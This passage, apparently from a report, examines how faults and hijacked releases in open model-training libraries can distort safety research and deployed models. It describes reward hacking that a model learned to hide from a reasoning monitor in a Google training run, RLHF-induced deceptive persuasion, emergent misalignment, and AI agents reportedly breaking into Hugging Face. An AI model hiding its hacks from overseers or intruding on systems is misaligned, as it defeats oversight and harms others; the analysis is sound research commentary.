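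On the shortened stories, Wen's team pointed out that popular libraries such as trlX routinely truncate text. The largest AI companies may be able to afford reinforcement learning on long documents, but many others can't. The team described the study as a model organism, meaning a model that researchers deliberately train under flawed conditions to study the result. They acknowledged that people could disagree about the line between intended and unintended deception, and they thought the effect of details such as truncation was worth studying.

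The reply is partly convincing about the reward model. In the earlier experiments the team cited, judges had help, such as a tool that confirmed quotations or a second model arguing the other side. This study's reward model had neither. But a supervisor who knows too little is a realistic problem, and the evaluators did make additional mistakes, whatever the cause.

The paper is much less convincing about the language model. Research on oversight is about what happens when a model knows more than its supervisor. Here the model usually didn't know the answer either, so it could not learn to be honest about it. Small companies may well truncate long documents, but a company that noticed its model couldn't see the relevant text would fix the problem. The paper also contrasts its work with studies that had used "non-standard engineering practices" to produce deception, so a reader would not expect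 a model organism. The reading experiments support the narrower claim that RLHF can make a model better at defending guesses if neither the model nor its grader can see the evidence.

### Where the cut happened

trlX does truncate long prompts. trlX calculates the space for a prompt by subtracting the maximum length of the answer from a total length. In the programming task the study's settings were 768 tokens in total and 384 for the answer, which left 384 for the problem. With a total of 2,048, the value in an example from CarperAI, the same calculation would have left 1,664.

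The user chooses the total. trlX's *Configs* reference page lists it as a required value with no default, although trlX's ready-made configurations fill it in. CarperAI advises people who run out of GPU memory to start with a total of 128 tokens and increase it from there, and a comment beside that advice warns that trlX will truncate anything longer. During training, the trlX code that loads prompts removes whatever doesn't fit from the end without displaying a message.

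A user could easily lose text this way without noticing, but Chandna and colleagues traced the cut in the reading experiment to the study's own code, where a function shortened the story while assembling the prompt. The prompts were probably short enough by the time trlX received them, so a warning in trlX would never have appeared. The study's code also left the story out of what it sent to the reward model, and shortened the programming problems before training. The study's researchers set the limit and wrote the code that applied it, though the library's approach to length may have made a low limit seem normal.

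Other libraries handle long prompts differently. verl's *Config Explanation* lists settings that limit prompts to 512 tokens and raise an error for longer ones, so users have to decide how to handle them. An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives SFT a default limit of at most 1,024 tokens and reminds users to set a suitable value. Wen's team is therefore right that length limits are common. Stopping with an error is the safer default because it takes users only a few minutes to deal with and prevents them from training on fragments by accident. Such an error would have helped here only if the team had left the shortening to the library.

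More maintainers would probably not have prevented the problem, because trlX did what its documentation described, and reviewing a library does not include reviewing every program that uses it. The end of trlX's development may have mattered indirectly. Llama 3.1, which could read whole stories, came out a couple of months before the paper. By then trlX had gone without changes for about half a year, and an active library might have made it easier to switch models. But Wen's team attributed the limit to the cost of computing, not to the state of the library.

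People who reused the code were best placed to find the fault, and they could do so because Wen's team had published the code and a trained model. They did not need special knowledge of PPO. Counting how often the model answered A and B was enough to raise suspicion, and printing a few finished prompts would have revealed the cause. Someone on the original team could have done both in an afternoon, but the results matched what the team expected, and researchers have less reason to look for bugs in a result they find plausible.

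### How the result has traveled

Later papers have often cited the study as an example of misalignment that arises naturally. A reading list on the coevolution of humans and AI, which includes work from 2026, calls it an "empirical demonstration" and repeats the increases of 24.1 and 18.3 points. Nobody seems to have counted how many citations mention the re-examination, which Chandna and colleagues presented at the same conference a year after the original. Readers who find only the 2025 paper in the conference proceedings will still read in its abstract that the experiment used a standard RLHF pipeline.

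In this study, the missing text probably made RLHF look more dangerous than it was, at least in the reading task, whereas the SFT faults had made new training methods look better than they were. A safety team that relied on the reading results might work on the wrong remedy, such as training people to spot persuasive arguments, when the first thing to fix was the truncated input.

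## Malicious packages and unsafe file loading

The missing story text and the faults in DeepSpeed and in the averaging of the loss were accidents, but attackers can also harm a library's users deliberately. They may gain control of the library's releases, or publish a model file that runs hidden commands when the library opens it. Both attacks are easier in some ways when a project has few maintainers, but several attacks in 2026 succeeded against companies with far more staff than OpenRLHF.

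### The newcomer who took over xz Utils

xz Utils is a small set of compression programs that most Linux systems include. Its founder, Lasse Collin, looked after it without pay. In late 2021 a developer using the name Jia Tan began to contribute. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* quotes an email from mid-2022 in which Collin wrote that Tan might get a bigger role, and reminded readers that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Days later someone called Jugar Kumar complained that, at the current rate, the next version would hardly appear that year. Cox calls this a pressure email. Whoever wrote it, the complaint gave Collin another reason to share the work.

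Tan eventually became co-maintainer and could add code without anyone's approval, according to The Intercept (2024). An investigation described by the security company Duo found that Tan added testing code for the backdoor in March 2023, 11 months before the malicious versions came out. The backdoor could have let its makers run commands on other people's computers through SSH, the standard program for remote login.

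No reviewer caught the backdoor in xz Utils. The developer Andres Freund found it after he noticed, while measuring the speed of a database, that the login program was using "a surprising amount of CPU". By then only some Linux distributions had adopted the compromised versions.

Measuring the project's bus factor would not have revealed the threat, because Tan's arrival gave the project a second maintainer and made it look safer. The case also helps explain why the people who rescued projects in Avelino and colleagues' survey had trouble getting permission to change the code. A tired maintainer can judge a stranger only by the quality of their work, and Tan's looked good for about two years. If someone offered to revive trlX today, CarperAI's former developers would find it hard to tell whether that person was a devoted user or an attacker like Tan.

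### LiteLLM's stolen release credentials

Stealing a maintainer's credentials is much quicker than earning trust. LiteLLM lets a program use many companies' language models through one interface. It isn't a training library, but more than 2,300 other packages require it, so people can install it without realizing it.

On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to the Python Package Index (PyPI), 13 minutes apart. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran automatically in its release process. Attackers had compromised Trivy and apparently used it to steal the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. They uploaded their files directly to PyPI and left the public code on GitHub unchanged, so even a careful review of that code would not have revealed the attack.

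The malicious code collected passwords, cloud-computing keys and other credentials and sent them to servers the attackers controlled. In the first version, it ran only if a program used one particular part of LiteLLM, but in the second, it ran every time Python started, even during installation.

Accounts differ on how long the versions were available. LiteLLM's developers say about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* reports 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports two hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. These counts work out to about 1,000 and 800 downloads a minute, so most of the difference between them comes from the length of the period. PyPI's figures are probably more reliable, since its staff run the site and removed the versions.

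Automated systems make many of the downloads, so neither count is the number of victims. The security company SOCRadar later estimated that the attack had exposed more than 2,500 organizations.

Users noticed the malware partly because it had a bug, so more careful attackers might have gone unnoticed for longer. In the second version, the code started a new Python process, which ran the code again and started another, until the processes overwhelmed the computer. The first report reached PyPI after an hour and 19 minutes, and 12 more followed. A slowdown also led to the discovery of the xz attack.

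Once the malware was public, bot accounts flooded the GitHub discussion about it. Rami McCarthy, whose analysis FutureSearch cites, found that 76% of those accounts had also helped drown out earlier warnings about Trivy. A project with one or two maintainers could easily lose track of real reports among so many bot comments. In this case, PyPI's separate button for reporting malware reduced this problem.

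Whether a user got the malicious code depended largely on how they had specified the version. FutureSearch found that 88% of the packages that require LiteLLM would have accepted one of the two bad versions. The official ready-to-run image of LiteLLM was unaffected because it listed exact versions. PyPI now also suggests waiting a set period, such as three days, before installing any new release, so that researchers have time to scan it. A three-day wait would have protected users from both LiteLLM versions but not from the xz backdoor, which was available for weeks. Waiting also delays bug fixes, so PyPI advises people to install security updates immediately.

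### Hijacked packages at larger projects

The case closest to the training libraries came five weeks later and involved PyTorch Lightning, a widely used package for training all kinds of neural networks. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026) reports that attackers compromised the publisher's account and published two malicious versions on April 30, 2026. The code collected developers' credentials and could spread by publishing infected versions of other packages. The official advisory, OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), rates the severity at 9.8 out of 10 and tells anyone who installed either version to replace all their credentials and rebuild the affected machines.

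| Software | Malicious release | Maintainer | How the attackers were able to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| xz Utils | February 2024 | One volunteer, later joined by the attacker | Earned the right over about two years |
| LiteLLM | March 2026 | A company | Stolen credentials |
| PyTorch Lightning | April 2026 | A company | Compromised publisher account |
| LiteLLM | October 2026 | A company | Stolen GitHub tokens |
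| Microsoft's agent-framework | November 2026 | Microsoft | Probably a compromised account |

Attackers also hijacked the official Python package of Mistral, the French AI company, in May 2026. LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the attack attributes it to TeamPCP, the group that SOCRadar blames for the March attack on LiteLLM.

The November case is the clearest evidence that money doesn't prevent malicious releases. OpenSourceMalware's *Official Microsoft agent-framework PyPI package compromised* (2026) reports that the two malicious versions came from the legitimate publisher. Users who checked the package's name and origin would have found nothing unusual. The code also requested fresh access tokens from Microsoft's and GitHub's cloud services. These tokens expire quickly, but an attacker who receives them immediately can use them first.

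LiteLLM's second compromise is more discouraging because its developers had worked hard to prevent it. After March they hired outside investigators, compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with the public code and built a new release process. They also adopted Trusted Publishing, which leaves no long-lived password to steal. FutureSearch had argued that this would have prevented the March attack. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in October attackers used stolen GitHub tokens both to submit malicious packages and to approve them. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang) confirms that the project's own release process then published the packages. This time the compromise also reached the ready-to-run images, which had been safe in March. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues,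 2026) reports that Microsoft's researchers found the same kind of malware as before, which steals credentials and runs when Python starts.

Trusted Publishing still removes the easiest route for attackers, but it moves the risk from the PyPI account to the GitHub account. Its protection therefore depends on how well the people who can approve a release secure their accounts. Neither verl nor OpenRLHF used it for the releases described earlier.

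Having more people who can publish a package makes account theft more likely but recovery easier. If each publishing account had a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, the risk would be 1% for OpenRLHF, which had one such account in 2025, and about 4.9% for TRL, which had five. After an attack, though, a second maintainer can publish a clean version while the first is asleep or locked out. PyPI's staff can quarantine any package themselves, which helps small projects most, but they can't write the replacement.

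Thin maintenance explains the xz backdoor much better than it explains the AI cases, where attackers got past teams with paid engineers. Compared with those teams, a small project mainly lacks the capacity to recover from an attack.

### Why opening a model file can run code

A trained model is mostly a long list of numbers, which should be harmless to read on their own, but PyTorch's traditional format stores them with pickle, Python's general method for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and these can include calls to other functions. Whoever makes the file can therefore run commands on the computer of anyone who opens it.

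PyTorch has a setting, `weights_only`, that is meant to restrict loading to plain data. It was off by default before version 2.6. Newer formats such as safetensors avoid unsafe loading by storing only numbers and their descriptions.

Post-training nearly always begins with a downloaded model, so people who train models routinely open other people's files. Two published vulnerabilities in LLaMA-Factory show how a library can expose its users to the risk of opening such files.

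| | CVE-2025-46567 | CVE-2025-53002 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the unsafe loading happened | A script that converts Baichuan 2 models | The training process |
| Published | April 23, 2025 | June 26, 2025 |
| Severity out of 10 | 6.1 | 8.3 or 9.8 |
| Affected versions | Before 0.9.3 | Up to and including 0.9.3 |

The first is the milder one. According to OSV's *LLaMA-Factory Allows Arbitrary Code Execution via Unsafe Deserialization in Ilamafy_baichuan2.py* (2025), the script opened model files from a folder without adequate protection. To exploit this, an attacker needed some access to the computer, and a user had to run the script.

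The second could affect ordinary training. When a user entered the location of a saved model in LLaMA-Factory's web interface, the library looked on Hugging Face's site for an accompanying file containing the value head, a small addition that lets a language model output a score. OSV's *GHSA-xj56-p8mm-qmxj* reports that LLaMA-Factory then opened this file without the `weights_only` setting. *CVE-2025-53002 Detail*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), says the victim would notice nothing and lists version 0.9.4 as the first with a fix.

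Averlon's *CVE-2025-53002* rates the severity of this vulnerability at 8.3, while cve.yack.one's *CVE-2025-53002* gives 9.8, a figure it credits to the US database. The higher score is for an attack that works over a network without an account or any action by the victim. That fits a web interface that anyone on the internet can reach, but it is probably too high if the attacker first has to persuade someone to try a malicious model. Users with PyTorch 2.6 or later had the safe setting by default, but LLaMA-Factory accepted any version from 2.0 onwards, so many others may not have had it.

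The two flaws have almost the same cause. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-46567 llamafactory* lists only versions before 0.9.3 as vulnerable to the first flaw, but version 0.9.3 still contained the second. Searching the code for the loading function would probably have found both. TRL's duplicated code carries a similar risk.

The records include publication dates but not when the developers learned of the flaws or released the fixes, so it is unclear how long the fixes took.

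### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face makes TRL and Transformers and hosts many of the models that people train with them, so an intruder there could in principle affect a large part of the field. In July 2026, AI agents broke into its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intrusion began with a malicious dataset that made one of the company's computers run code while processing it, much as an unsafe model file can. The agents then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

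The company did not know at first whose agents they were. The Record later reported that they belonged to OpenAI. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites researchers who described an earlier episode, in May. They said OpenAI agents had flooded RubyGems, the package site for the Ruby language, with 2,000 packages and tried to steal access keys. OpenAI said that the agents' tasks were benign.

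No account of the July break-in reports a change to TRL, Transformers or any other library. Hugging Face said it had checked its published packages and container images and found them clean. It also said it had no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The statement about packages and images is stronger because it reports a completed check.

But the agents did reach some source-control repositories, where developers store code, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026). Dubach also points out that the absence of an unauthorized release does not prove that the agents lacked permission to make changes.

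### Stolen credentials and covert changes to training

There is strong evidence that attackers use AI packages to steal credentials. Malicious code in LiteLLM, PyTorch Lightning and Microsoft's package stole credentials, and those taken through Trivy gave attackers access to LiteLLM. PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers use the credentials from each theft to attack the next package.

An attacker might instead alter a loss or a reward so that models trained with the library learn something their developers did not intend. None of the incidents above involved this, and they offer little basis for estimating how likely it is.

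Most criminals would have little reason to sabotage a training objective. Stolen cloud keys are valuable immediately, whereas a sabotaged objective is useful to an attacker only if someone trains an important model with it and the effect survives later training and testing. A hijacked release is also a poor way to carry out the sabotage. PyPI removed the compromised LiteLLM versions within hours, and advisories then listed the exact versions to delete. A team that had started a training run with a bad version would know to start again.

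A patient insider like Jia Tan would have a better chance. A changed loss function would not contact a suspicious server and need not slow the computer down, the two signs that exposed the other attacks. DeepSpeed's accidental bug stayed in the code for about a year and a half while runs finished normally. Comparing a published package with its public code, as LiteLLM's developers did after March, would not reveal a change that a trusted maintainer had made in the public code. Someone who understood the mathematics would have to read the code, and few people regularly do that for these libraries.

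An attacker who stole the keys to a team's cloud storage could replace its training data or finished model without changing a library. The LiteLLM malware collected keys of that kind, but LiteLLM's developers and PyPI describe only the theft, not anyone using the keys to replace data or models.

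## Which models and studies depend on these libraries, and how a fault reaches safety

The harm a faulty or hijacked library can do depends on who trains with it, and public information about that is incomplete. Some developers of open-weight models and many academic researchers name their training software. Companies that adapt an open model for their own products mostly do so in private.

### Who trains with what

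The dependence is clearest when a model's developer also wrote the training code, as with ByteDance's Seed-Thinking-v1.5 (verl) and NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B (NeMo-Aligner). The Chinese company MiniMax trained MiniMax-M2.5 with its own framework, Forge. According to Hugging Face, Forge handles millions of samples a day from more than 100,000 different agent setups, with up to 200,000 tokens of context. Some samples take far longer to generate than others, so hundreds of GPUs can sit idle if a library waits for the slowest one before each update. TRL's standard GRPO trainer still worked that way in March 2026, which helps explain why a large developer would write its own code.

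Publishing a library is weaker evidence that a company trains its own models with it. Google publishes Tunix and Alibaba publishes ROLL, but that doesn't mean Google trained Gemini with Tunix or Alibaba trained Qwen with ROLL. PyTorch's *Miles* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning library from RadixArk with ready-made recipes for DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.6. These recipes let other people train the models further, but they don't show how the original developers trained them. Still, a fault in Miles could affect later versions of four unrelated model families.

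Much less is known about companies that fine-tune open models. Hugging Face says TRL powers production systems but doesn't name any, and admits it can't measure TRL's full reach because most deployments are private.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish safety research on their own models but often give few details of the training. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, make this complaint about two studies led by Anthropic researchers. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, note that an OpenAI study of misaligned models didn't report whether fine-tuning changed all the model's parameters. A reader who can't find that out is unlikely to learn which library ran the training, or whether it had a fault that somebody has since corrected elsewhere.

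### Safety studies that name their software

Academic studies are easier to trace. One example is the research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow harmful task makes it misbehave much more broadly. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 answers to ordinary programming requests. The answers contained undisclosed security flaws. Afterwards the models sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. GPT-4o did so about 20% of the time, and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct 4.7% of the time.

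Betley and colleagues released their data and fine-tuning code, and Drake and Eberstadt repeated the experiment in a pipeline built on three Hugging Face libraries: Transformers, PEFT (which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model) and Accelerate (which spreads the work over several GPUs). With the same open model, they measured a rate of 6.6% (95% confidence interval 4.3% to 10.1%). A bug in one team's training script is therefore unlikely to have produced the original result, but a fault in lower-level software that both teams used could have affected both results.

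Another attempt failed. In the personal blog post *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)*, xplorer1 used TRL and PEFT with the same model and data, but the fine-tuned model tended to answer with code instead of misaligned text. The post doesn't establish the cause. xplorer1 had stored the model's parameters in four bits each to save memory, which could have affected the result more than anything in TRL.

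| Study | Models trained | Training software |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, DeepSeek-Coder-7B | trlX |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Qwen2.5 models, mainly with 32 billion parameters | Transformers, PEFT, Accelerate |
| xplorer1 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | TRL, PEFT |
| *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models | OpenAI's fine-tuning service, Tinker |

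The last study in the table used cloud training services instead of running a library itself. It trained its Qwen models through Tinker and its GPT models through OpenAI's equivalent. The provider maintains the training code, so researchers don't have to worry about an abandoned repository. But they also can't read OpenAI's code to look for a dropped gradient, as Limozin and colleagues did with DeepSpeed.

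### A model that learned less than its developer believes

The DeepSpeed fault best illustrates the simplest way a library fault can reach a deployed model. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on a dataset that includes 200 examples of refusing dangerous requests, and the fault drops 14 of the 16 micro-batches in each batch. Each example has a one in eight chance of affecting the model on each pass through the data. If the library shuffles the data before each pass, the chance that an example is dropped in all three of three passes is (7/8)³, or 67%. About 134 of the 200 refusals would have no effect.

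The model would probably still refuse the most obvious requests, because it would have learned from the other 66 examples. Its developer might notice a gap only by testing the kinds of request the lost examples covered.

There is strong evidence that this route impairs learning, at least in mathematics. It is reasonable to guess that it also impairs safety training, but nobody seems to have tested this. Limozin and colleagues, Tang and Munos, and the Hugging Face team that investigated phantom clipping all measured the faults in their own experimental models, and none of them traced a fault to a deployed model that had become less safe.

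That is only weak reassurance, because a deployed model could have been affected without outsiders being able to tell. To make the connection, they would need to know which library and version the developer used, whether it turned on offloading and how it split its batches. Developers rarely publish all of this.

### A change in behavior that ordinary tests miss

A worse outcome would be a model that does its job as well as before but is less safe. Something close to this happened at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The penalty was meant to discourage shortcuts, such as getting a program past its tests without solving the problem, but a model can also avoid it by no longer writing about what it is doing.

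Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the detailed results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the model's solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the reasoning didn't mention would have increased from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who monitored the run by searching the reasoning for talk of hacking would have thought the model was improving.

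Google also compared this with a similar run in which the model's reasoning was hidden, presumably from whatever assigned the penalty. In that run, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

The run was small and "not part of any production model". It is good evidence that a training mistake can alter safety-relevant behavior, but it took place inside a frontier laboratory, so it is not evidence that open libraries cause such mistakes. A user of an open library could easily make the same mistake, for example by sending a model's whole output to a grader that should see only the final answer. The mistake would then be in the user's code, as it was when Wen and colleagues' program shortened the stories.

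Research on emergent misalignment also suggests that choices that look like technical details can change the result. Drake and Eberstadt trained a general-purpose Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on the insecure code. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, 3.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% when they trained all the parameters. The learning rate, training program and hardware also differed, so the number of trained parameters may not explain the whole gap. Training all the parameters does not reliably prevent misalignment, since doing so on bad medical advice produced misaligned answers about 22% of the time.

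The text format also mattered. With LoRA, a run that used a plain format produced 4.8% misaligned answers, and a separate run that used the model's own chat format produced 2.1%. Training libraries often apply a chat format automatically, so a changed default could affect a result like this even if the mathematics is correct.

The length of training can matter even more. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and saved copies along the way. They compared each copy with one trained for the same time on secure code. In one run with the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1, the copy from step 8 of 40 had already learned 93% of the coding task and showed no significant misalignment. The final copy was clearly misaligned. Someone who checked only the coding task would have seen little difference between the two copies.

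Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both random seeds, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. But Schreiber and Goldstein looked for a change in each model's average score over 720 answers, and this method could miss a rate of a few percent like the one Drake and Eberstadt found.

These results also mean that a library fault wouldn't always make a model more dangerous. A fault that slows learning might stop a model trained on harmful data before it becomes misaligned, but it might leave a model trained to refuse too willing to help. With GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein used a learning-rate multiplier of 0.03 and removed 76.5% of the misalignment while keeping 97.7% of the model's performance on the coding task. A fault that changed the effective learning rate could similarly raise or lower misalignment much more than it changed task performance.

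A model can also pass such a change on to models trained on its answers. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used a deliberately misaligned version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a teacher. The original Llama model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, which rose to 25.6% after SFT on the teacher's answers to math problems, even though such answers seem unlikely to transmit bad advice. A developer using a correct library could therefore inherit a problem from a model trained with a faulty one. In these experiments, though, the teacher and student came from the same original model, and the teacher gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time, while no known library fault has had a comparable effect on a model.

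There is good evidence that training details can change how safe a model is while its performance on its main task still looks fine, but there is no documented case of a fault in an open library causing such a change.

### A false finding that others build on

The third way a fault can reach safety is through research, where errors have occurred. Library faults distorted comparisons between SFT and newer training methods, and shortened stories distorted Wen and colleagues' study of RLHF. Neither error directly harmed a user, but developers choose training methods and safety measures partly based on published results.

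Two open replications disagree about whether inoculation prompting works, which shows what may be at stake. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that models that learn reward hacking can become broadly misaligned, and that inoculation prompting largely prevents this. The method tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this setting, so that it doesn't learn to see itself as a cheat. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with open software. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems whose tests they had made incorrect, and gave it hints about how to cheat. The model became misaligned, and inoculation prompting prevented it. But an earlier open replication by Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from the method.

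The two groups may disagree because they used different training problems, and there is no evidence that a software fault was involved. But a developer deciding whether to rely on inoculation prompting would want to rule out a fault by running one group's problems through the other's training code several times. Comparing one run in each library would show very little, because Jose and Stastny's five runs without inoculation prompting had misalignment scores from 0.25 to 0.36.

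Of the three routes, this one has the best evidence that it has happened. Its harm is the hardest to measure, because it depends on what readers of the papers did afterwards.

### The case that maintenance matters little

There is good reason to doubt that library maintenance matters much for the safety of the most capable models. Their developers can afford to write their own training code, as MiniMax did, and a bug in TRL can't affect a model that wasn't trained with it. The maintainers of open libraries probably influence frontier models mainly through published research, plus any lower layers of software that the laboratories share with everyone else, such as the one that contained the DeepSpeed fault.

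In-house code has faults too, as Google's accident shows, and outsiders can't check it. That is a reason for better checks inside the laboratories, not for paying the maintainers of TRL. A stronger reply is that frontier developers aren't the only ones who release models. A company can fine-tune an open model that its developer aligned correctly and undo some of that alignment. In the insecure-code experiments, fine-tuning did this to models that had already been through safety training.

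The known faults mostly lowered scores. Dropped gradients, misweighted losses and phantom clipping all made models learn less. The faulty penalty in GRPO is an exception, because it could raise a model's measured reward while making its answers worse. A model that is worse at mathematics isn't obviously more dangerous, and a random programming error is unlikely to teach a model a coherent bad goal. But a fault that keeps a model from learning mathematics properly can also keep it from learning to refuse. Researchers found most of these faults by looking at losses, gradients and scores on tasks with a right answer, so they would have missed a fault that affected only refusals or honesty.

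The best reason to doubt that it matters who maintains these libraries is probably that models can be tested before release. A test of the finished model can catch bad behavior whether it came from the data, the library or the developer's own code. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon assesses specification gaming, cheating and overreach, and describes outside testing for dangerous capabilities. Even a small test can catch infrequent misbehavior. If 3.4% of a model's answers are misaligned, as in Drake and Eberstadt's LoRA runs, there is a 97% chance that 100 independent answers will include at least one misaligned answer.

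But a test can miss a fault if it uses the wrong questions. Drake and Eberstadt used eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for their interesting answers. On the 48 questions that Betley's team had chosen in advance, GPT-4o's rate was 6% instead of 20%, according to Schreiber and Goldstein. By the end of Google's run, a test that relies on the model's written reasoning would also have missed more than a third of the hacks.

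A company that fine-tunes an open model can't rely on the original developer's safety results and has to test its own version. Eshuijs and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train 11 older open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, in three simulated settings where some users rewarded harmful or flattering answers. Most of the models' earlier scores on safety benchmarks did not predict which models would learn to exploit those users. For resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), the correlation was between −0.09 and 0.21. Sycophancy scores were much better predictors in one setting, with a correlation of −0.87, as models that had been less sycophantic tended to learn less harmful behavior.

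## Who pays for upkeep, and which checks catch faults

A company that tests its fine-tuned model may find that the model complies with dangerous requests, but the test won't show whether the cause is the data, the company's own code or a library. Finding a fault in a library takes skilled work and some GPU time, and few of the people who download these libraries pay for either.

### Where the money comes from

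| Who pays | What the money mainly buys | What can end it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company that gains from the library's use | Engineers' salaries | A change of strategy | TRL |
| A research group | Methods the group needs for its own models and papers | A new research topic | verl in its first year |
| A start-up | Speed, new features and fixes its customers need | Failure, a sale or a different product | Unsloth, Axolotl, Miles |
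| A foundation's members | A legal home, events and shared test machines | Members leaving | DeepSpeed, Ray, vLLM |
| Donors and grant-makers | Computing time or a defined piece of work | The end of the gift or grant | Netmind.AI's GPUs for OpenRLHF |
| Nobody (volunteers) | Whatever the volunteers need or enjoy | Lack of time | Many contributors to every library |

Salaries can give maintainers time for slow investigations. All six people who traced TRL's phantom clipping worked at Hugging Face, according to the paper by Dirhoussi and colleagues, and one of them, Leandro von Werra, founded TRL. Hugging Face has a business reason to pay for this work because TRL loads models and data from the company's hosting site and can upload results there. A company that stops seeing such a reason can reassign the whole team at once, as Meta did with the torchtune team.

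Start-ups often repair the code their products are built on. Unsloth's work on the averaging error in 2024 also led to a correction in Hugging Face's trainers. In August 2026 Wing Lian of Axolotl and Olatunji Ruwase of Snowflake, a data company, improved one of DeepSpeed's ways of moving data from the GPU to ordinary memory. According to Navigara's *Olatunji Ruwase* page, the new version cut peak memory by 58%, the same as the older method, but each training step took about 6% longer instead of almost seven times as long. Customers notice an improvement like that immediately but are much less likely to notice a corrected gradient, so a start-up has less commercial reason to look for silent bugs.

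A grant usually has a fixed term and a defined result. It could pay someone to build a set of tests, but it is a poor way to pay for answering bug reports year after year.

### What the PyTorch Foundation provides

Several projects that the training libraries build on have a more permanent host, the PyTorch Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. In 2025 it began accepting projects other than PyTorch. It now hosts six: PyTorch, vLLM, DeepSpeed, Ray, Helion and the file format Safetensors, which Hugging Face contributed in April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026).

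| | Hosted project | Project in the ecosystem listing |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the name and other assets | The Linux Foundation | The original owner |
| Who decides | The project's maintainers, under open governance rules | The original owner |
| What the project gets | Legal and governance help, events, marketing, possible funding | Recognition and visibility |
| How it gets in | Sponsorship by a voting member of the technical council, then the council's approval | A review of its activity, documentation, tests and governance |
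| Examples | DeepSpeed, Ray, vLLM | verl, Unsloth, Miles |

The PyTorch Foundation does not list maintainers' salaries among the benefits of hosting. Hosting therefore solves only one of the two main problems that rescuers described in Avelino and colleagues' survey. The foundation could give a willing successor permission to change the code even if every earlier maintainer had disappeared, but the successor would still need time to do the work.

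None of the PyTorch Foundation's six hosted projects is a training library. An ecosystem listing doesn't protect users if a library's owner loses interest, because the owner still controls the name and accounts and can stop maintaining it. This could change, since the foundation plans to host reinforcement learning projects and give more hosted projects access to shared GPUs for their tests (PyTorch Foundation, 2026).

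The foundation depends on companies. It had 33 member organizations in February 2026, and its director at the time, Matt White, wrote that its test machines would not be sustainable without engineers and hardware from members and partners, including Meta, Amazon, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Still, these six companies are unlikely to all withdraw at once. DeepSpeed's upkeep is also spread out. Besides Ruwase and Lian, an engineer at Anyscale, the company behind Ray, signed off on one of the 2026 gradient repairs.

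But shared support did not prevent DeepSpeed's faults. DeepSpeed was already a hosted project in February 2026, when its offloading code was probably still dropping gradients. The correction came from outside users, Limozin and colleagues.

### Tests that pass with a wrong gradient

Most projects run automated tests on every proposed change, using tiny models to keep the tests quick. Such tests can miss faults, as a 2025 copy of the DPO tests for Hugging Face's TRL library shows. Most of the training tests trained a miniature Qwen model, then checked that the trainer had reported a loss and that the parameters had changed. Some used four micro-batches per update. If the trainer had dropped two of the four gradients, or reversed the sign of all of them, the parameters would still have changed and the test would have passed.

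These tests can catch crashes, such as those that follow an update to Transformers. A few others in the same file compare exact results. One shortens the prompt "The sky is" to its last two tokens and checks which tokens remain, so it would catch an accidental change in how TRL truncates text. Hugging Face may have added stricter tests since then.

No single test can find every silent bug. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026), which uses language models to look for such bugs, explains that the right result depends on the function, its input and how the program calls it. So someone has to work out what each piece of code should produce and write a check for it.

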